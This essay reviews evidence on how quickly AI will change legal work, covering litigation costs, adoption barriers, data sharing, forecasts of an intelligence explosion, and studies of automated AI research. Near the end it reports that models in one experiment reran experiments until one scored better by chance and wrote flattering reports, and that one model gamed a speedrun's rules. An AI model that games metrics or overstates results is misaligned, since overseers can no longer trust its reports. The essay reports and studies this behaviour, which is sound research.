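In a model of a legal dispute between a supplier and a customer, the supplier gains a lot by adopting AI first. The customer then has to follow, which puts both back where they started. The result is exaggerated because the model leaves out the facts of the case and courts' limits on the length of filings. But it explains how AI could spread quickly among lawyers without making disputes any cheaper.

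Curl and colleagues' historical example is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but lawyers asked for more documents and overwhelmed opponents with irrelevant ones. Large companies' average litigation costs, counting only cases with over $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. By one estimate, parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page used at trial. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because companies were also producing far more digital records in those years. Curl and colleagues accept that it can't show what digitisation caused.

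Contracts can grow in the same way. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, although one scholar thinks the extra pages respond to real legal risks. Negotiating a contract is less adversarial than a lawsuit because a good contract can leave both sides better off. Writing a will usually involves no opponent.

The third obstacle is the time people need to make decisions. If filing a claim becomes cheap, more people will file. Yonathan Arbel, a legal scholar, predicts two to five times as much litigation. Judges would then take longer, delegate more or make it harder to bring a case. Arbel calculates that moving all US funding for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Companies also need time to understand a contract before signing it, even if a model can draft 50 clauses in an instant. This obstacle is partly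 a choice, because AI could judge cases as well. Curl and colleagues oppose replacing human judges, partly on moral grounds.

### Does rapid uptake refute this account?

AI use among legal workers roughly tripled in a little over a year. Curl and colleagues expected AI to spread slowly through legal practice, which was too pessimistic if spread is measured by use. But most of their argument is about what happens after lawyers adopt AI, and there is little evidence on that. If they are right, filings and documents per case should rise over the next few years while the cost of resolving a dispute stays about the same, whereas that cost should fall if they are wrong.

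The practice rules mainly restrict people who sell legal help to the public and do not stop a licensed lawyer from using Claude, which may explain why lawyers could adopt AI quickly while services for people without a lawyer struggled. The rules also haven't stopped individuals from asking a general chatbot for legal help. People representing themselves made up most of the US entries in the database of AI hallucinations described earlier. The rules may therefore do more to prevent carefully designed legal services than to keep amateurs from relying on AI.

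Arizona and Utah show how much regulation can affect the supply of legal businesses. Arizona ended its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses authorised under the new system rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah let businesses apply for exemptions but later made them harder to get, and the number there fell from 39 to 11, although the regulator had received only 20 complaints in total. These figures cover all kinds of legal business, whether or not they use AI, and don't measure whether clients got better results.

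The contest argument is weakest where one side has no lawyer. More than 70% of people sued over debts in the United States lose by default because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. Debt collectors already file claims cheaply and in bulk. In the model above, a defendant who pays four times as much as the collector for each unit of legal work wins 20% of the time. If AI made their costs equal, the defendant would win 50% of the time. AI could therefore improve outcomes for poor defendants while doing little for two large companies with equally good lawyers.

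### Slow feedback or something else?

Slow feedback is a poor explanation for how many people in an occupation use AI. Managers may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, yet Bick and colleagues found that management, business and finance occupations have some of the highest adoption rates. Clerical workers, whose results are usually quick to check, use AI less than researchers had predicted from their tasks. The economists suggest modest technical skills, privacy and compliance rules as possible reasons. Adoption was higher than predicted in jobs that give people a lot of freedom over how they work.

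Feedback also can't explain why people doing the same task differ so much in how often they use AI. Two lawyers drafting similar contracts will wait equally long to learn whether the contracts hold up, yet one may use AI every day and the other never. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs include some tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. People seem to need to learn to use AI only once before they can apply it to different tasks. Managers also matter. In organisations that have adopted AI, Gallup found that employees whose managers actively support its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. Enthusiastic teams may attract supportive managers, so the support may not cause all of the difference.

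Liability probably affects which tasks people hand over to AI. Adoption is low in some work involving care or safety, where a mistake could harm someone. For example, Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude to authorise drug refills, which a language model could in theory speed up. In law, a court can fine a lawyer for a bad filing she signed, whichever tool she used, but not for a poor summary that never leaves the office. Law360 found that lawyers still mostly use AI for "surface level" tasks such as summaries. These are also the easiest tasks for a lawyer to check, so the survey doesn't show whether lawyers choose them for that reason or because they fear liability.

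Hourly billing gives law firms a reason to hold back on AI. If a case takes 10% fewer hours, a firm that bills by the hour earns 10% less from it and has to raise its rates or find more work to make up the difference. Companies' own lawyers don't have this problem, and 56% of them use AI three or more times a week, compared with 47% at law firms. That fits the billing explanation, but the gap is small, and in-house lawyers also do more routine contract work, which suits AI. Small firms may have more time to save on work they can't bill for. In a 2017 survey by the legal software company Clio, lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an average eight-hour day. If AI halved that time, it would free just over an hour, while halving the time spent on everything else, such as finding clients and chasing payments, would free almost three.

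Ease of checking matters more for how much people delegate. An agent that can run its own tests can work for hours without supervision, while a lawyer has to read what the model wrote. Daily use is much higher in technology than in professional services, which is consistent with this, although people can use AI often without delegating much to it. Delegation also depends on the product. When people write a blog post in Claude's chat products, they typically go back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, a tool built for programmers, the typical session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt (Anthropic, 2026). A blog post is no easier to check in one product than in the other. People who choose Claude Code may be more comfortable delegating, but some of coding's lead in delegation probably comes from better tools and more practised users.

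Habit is the obstacle to adoption most likely to weaken on its own, because people who learn to use AI for one task tend to try it on others. Firms can also change how they bill, and some clients will press them to. More experience with AI won't remove practice rules or liability unless courts or legislatures also act.

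## Whether automated AI research would remove these limits

Automated AI research won't by itself change the rules on who may practise law, but it could change how models learn. Models need far more data than people do, and most of what lawyers do never becomes public. Patel says the leading AI companies plan to handle jobs like this by automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers find a way for models to learn from less data. Patel leaves open whether AI systems that learn so inefficiently can do that research.

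### From automated research to automated work

Forethought thinks they probably can, and that most other work would follow quickly. Its argument has five steps.

1. AI companies can do AI research on their own computers. If a model is bad at some research task, the company can study what went wrong, write examples and tests for that task, and train the model on them. It doesn't have to wait for a client or a court.

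2. Once AI does this research about as well as people, AI software improves much faster, even with little growth in computing hardware. Forethought starts the clock when a company would make as much progress with only AI researchers as with only human ones. By then, it estimates, the company might have ten times as much research labour. If labour accounts for about half of progress and computing power for the rest, software would improve about $10^{0.5} \approx 3$ times as fast, and AI overall about twice as fast.

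3. The automated researchers find a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. People prove that this is possible. Forethought is unsure that better training from scratch would be enough, but it also expects big improvements in learning from the context window and in practice data that AI generates from a few real examples. AI researchers could also search for entirely new approaches.

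4. The new way of learning works in other fields. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a learning program from Google DeepMind, mastered each game by practising it. Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved for hunting and can learn string theory.

5. AI companies collect data on real jobs, which takes a few months. In competitive industries, AI learns to do most of the work within about a year of the software intelligence explosion.

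For this to work, only the method of learning has to carry over from coding to law. Experiments on transfer usually test whether skill at coding carries over, which isn't required here.

Forethought's examples are evidence that learning methods work in many fields, but weaker evidence that they can work with little data. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and games have exact rules and a clear winner. Transformers usually need a lot of data in each new field. Of these examples, only the brain learns almost anything from little data. That proves such a method can exist, but not that automated researchers would find it within a year or two.

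Recent progress in this kind of learning is also uneven. Epoch AI had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated card game, and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than models from a year before. But the newer models started at a higher level, and Epoch AI saw no evidence that they learned better as they played. This may have changed, because GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, needed fewer moves than most people to work out the ARC-AGI-3 games.

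### The slowdowns Forethought expects

Forethought accepts that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste, and skills learned through RL still seem to transfer poorly to other tasks. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. The shortage of data that holds AI back in law could therefore also delay the automated research that is supposed to overcome it.

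Forethought expects two further slowdowns once the explosion has begun, one of which it calls a "paradigm tax". Models learned today's AI techniques from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. When AI invents a replacement for those techniques, models will have only a handful of AI-written papers to learn from, which won't be enough to make up the difference.

The other slowdown comes when AI has no better human experts left to copy. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Once AI is better than the bankers, it will have to produce better examples than any person can, probably by thinking about each one for a long time.

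Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, and it doesn't expect them to stop progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If both steps took 50% longer, the first would last six months and the second a month and a half, so the second would still be faster.

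That reasoning depends on the handicap staying about the same from one step to the next. If the handicap multiplied the length of the first step by 1.5 and the second by six, both steps would last six months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but nobody can measure the handicap yet.

Forethought also sets aside obstacles unrelated to data. Some improvements to AI software work best in larger training runs, which need more computing power. Forethought says this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. So even if Forethought is right about data, the explosion may not happen.

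### Learning inside a data centre

Reed took the opposite view in *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026). Reed expects AI that improves itself in isolation to get better mainly at its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

He argues that sample efficiency can't help where there is no relevant data. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most jobs now lack data in the same way, since the internet mostly holds advice about them.

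Reed also doubts that automated researchers could perfect a new way of learning in a data centre, because they would need a wide range of real problems to compare learning methods. Forethought replies that they could use digital tasks. They could develop a method on code and mathematics, then test how well an AI using it learns a video game, specialised accounting software or a badly designed government computer system. If the method worked for all of those, Forethought thinks it would probably work for real jobs too.

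The two differ most on this premise. Forethought thinks success on varied digital tasks would be good evidence that a learning method works in the wider economy, and Reed doesn't. Both agree that AI will eventually learn real jobs and that it needs data from those jobs to do so. But if Forethought is right, companies could start with a finished method and need only a few months of data. If Reed is right, they would have to use methods in real businesses to find out which ones work, which would take much longer.

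Forethought's position seems stronger for a lot of legal work. Legal research and drafting happen on a computer, so the gap between digital tasks and the real work is small. Reed makes an exception for coding and some legal work, because an AI company needs both and can learn from using its own product.

His objection is stronger for settlement talks, where the result depends on how the other side reacts. Recordings of past talks would help, but they might go out of date once both sides used AI to negotiate. Reed similarly raises the possibility that the tasks in the economy will shift as AI spreads.

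Reed is also mainly disputing that AI will far surpass people in every field, while Forethought's last step only requires AI to do the jobs people do now. A model could learn an ordinary lawyer's job from recordings of ordinary lawyers, but to find a strategy no lawyer has tried, it would need to see how courts and opponents respond.

### Who would hand over the data

Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That adds up to

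$$1{,}000 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 330 \text{ years}$$

of experience, more than any professional gets in a lifetime. For a job that only one person does, AI would have to shadow that person, which would take longer.

A thousand litigators could supply plenty of examples of drafting and research this way but few complete cases, because more than half of US federal civil cases last longer than four months. The recordings would show how some cases began and how others ended, but rarely both for the same case. AI companies could fill in the earlier stages from old files if they could get them.

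Many companies would refuse to share their private data because it may be their main advantage over rivals, and an AI company that trained on it could sell the resulting skill to those rivals. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

One of Forethought's two answers is that AI companies could pay enough for the data. A model trained on the data could earn far more across the whole economy than the data's owner could earn alone, so an AI company could offer the owner more than the owner's expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares.

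But companies might do better by holding out, and Forethought gives an example. Three companies supply the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because nobody can do without it. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they made before. Even if all three agree to sell and split the $9 equally, each can make an extra dollar by backing out. So they may never reach a deal, even though one could make them all richer.

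Forethought finds its other answer more convincing. An AI company could train a separate copy of its model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it. The firm would keep its advantage, although the model would learn more slowly than one trained on data from many firms. Staff might resist being replaced, and the firm would have to trust the AI company to honor the agreement. But once one firm in a competitive industry had made such a deal, the others would find it hard not to do the same.

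Law firms have a harder problem, because many of the secrets in their files belong to their clients, and the firms may have no right to sell them at any price. A model exclusive to one firm doesn't fully solve this either, since the firm's clients may compete with each other. If the model learned from one client's files the lowest settlement that client would accept, it could reveal this while working for another client.

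Forethought doubts that legal barriers will matter much, though it accepts that they could cause real delay in heavily regulated industries. It points out that companies already store sensitive data with cloud providers, that training could take place on a firm's own systems, and that AI could remove protected details. But training a model on data differs from storing it, because the model then uses what it learned for everyone it serves. Removing protected details could also remove what the model needs to learn from, since the reason for accepting $60,000 may make no sense without the facts that identify the client.

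Large companies could probably share legal data more easily than law firms could. An insurer that defends thousands of similar claims owns many of the files, knows how each claim ended and can itself consent to sharing them. It would still need to protect other people's information and avoid losing legal privilege.

Forethought's one-year estimate is for competitive industries. Rules on who may practise law and own a law firm limit competition in legal services, so law could take longer even if the estimate is right for most work.

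### How much of AI research AI can do

The most detailed look inside an AI company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 times or three times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

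Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

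The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

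METR also warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. This matters for law because progress may have doubled mainly in work where AI was already ahead. In Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work, even the two models that scored highest on the original index fell short.

Tests in which AI had to do the research alone gave much weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers then compared the results with those of a recent method invented by people, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes.

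GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The task had a clear numerical score, so a lack of automatic checks can't explain why the models failed to match the human method.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their reports made the results look better than they were. A company that relied on such reports would need people to check them, which would use up some of the time saved.

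Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better, but still didn't match it. Claude Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the original paper, so having the right idea was not enough. The experiment is directly relevant to Forethought's third step, because Forethought lists this kind of self-teaching among the promising ways to learn from less data.

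Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less clearly defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions from two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, with scores of two out of six and one out of six.

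The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas were close to those of the original authors. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of the money for running the model.

The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So a model judge can identify problems that an agent can't fix, which could be a problem in law too.

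Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model.

### Why all three results can be true

| | METR | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the research | Anthropic's staff, with AI | AI alone | AI alone |
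| Newest models | Unreleased, trained up to October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which probably knew the method | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How they measured success | Mostly tasks that are easy to check | Gain compared with a human method | Review by the original authors |
| Result | About twice the earlier pace | For models new to the method, 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and no improvement (Claude Fable 5) | Both papers rejected |

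METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together. If people choose the ideas and AI does much of the engineering, research can speed up a lot even though AI can't yet do good research alone. METR heard that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and, by McCandlish's account, concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

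A simple formula shows how far this kind of help can go. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $a$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/a}$$

If engineering is half of the work and AI makes it 12 times faster, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, research would only double in speed. To go ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, including much of what the agents did badly. A company that has doubled the speed of its research may therefore still be a long way from automating it.

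The formula also helps explain a large gap in METR's evidence. In informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even if that estimate were right, the whole company wouldn't necessarily be 12 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if staff did everything four times faster, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast.

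AI can already beat people at narrow research tasks scored by a fixed measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable cut the best known time for training a small image-recognition program from 1.98 seconds to 1.828. The model also broke the spirit of the rules in several ways, and people had to work out how much of its improvement was real.

The tests of AI working alone may also be out of date. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and no outsider has published a test of whether they can do research alone. Owen and Bye point out that the models they tested did far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

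### Forecasts for 2027

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report led many people to expect automated AI research sooner. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

To forecast a date for law, a forecaster also has to assume how quickly other fields would follow coding. In the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which Reed quotes, AI becomes "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within a year of fully automated coding. Those tasks would include most legal work.

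That is about as fast as Forethought expects, or faster, and it requires most of the same premises. AI would have to learn law with very little new data from lawyers, or get the data it needs almost immediately. The prediction is about what AI will be able to do, so it doesn't require law firms to have adopted AI by then.

Todd's extrapolation uses data on AI research at one company. It is good reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but little evidence of how quickly other fields would follow. Someone who agrees with Reed could accept the 2027 date for AI research and still expect law to take years longer.

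Forecasters have also recently underestimated the pace of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team didn't expect a substantial speed-up either, according to Mowshowitz. Toner and colleagues concluded in January that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.
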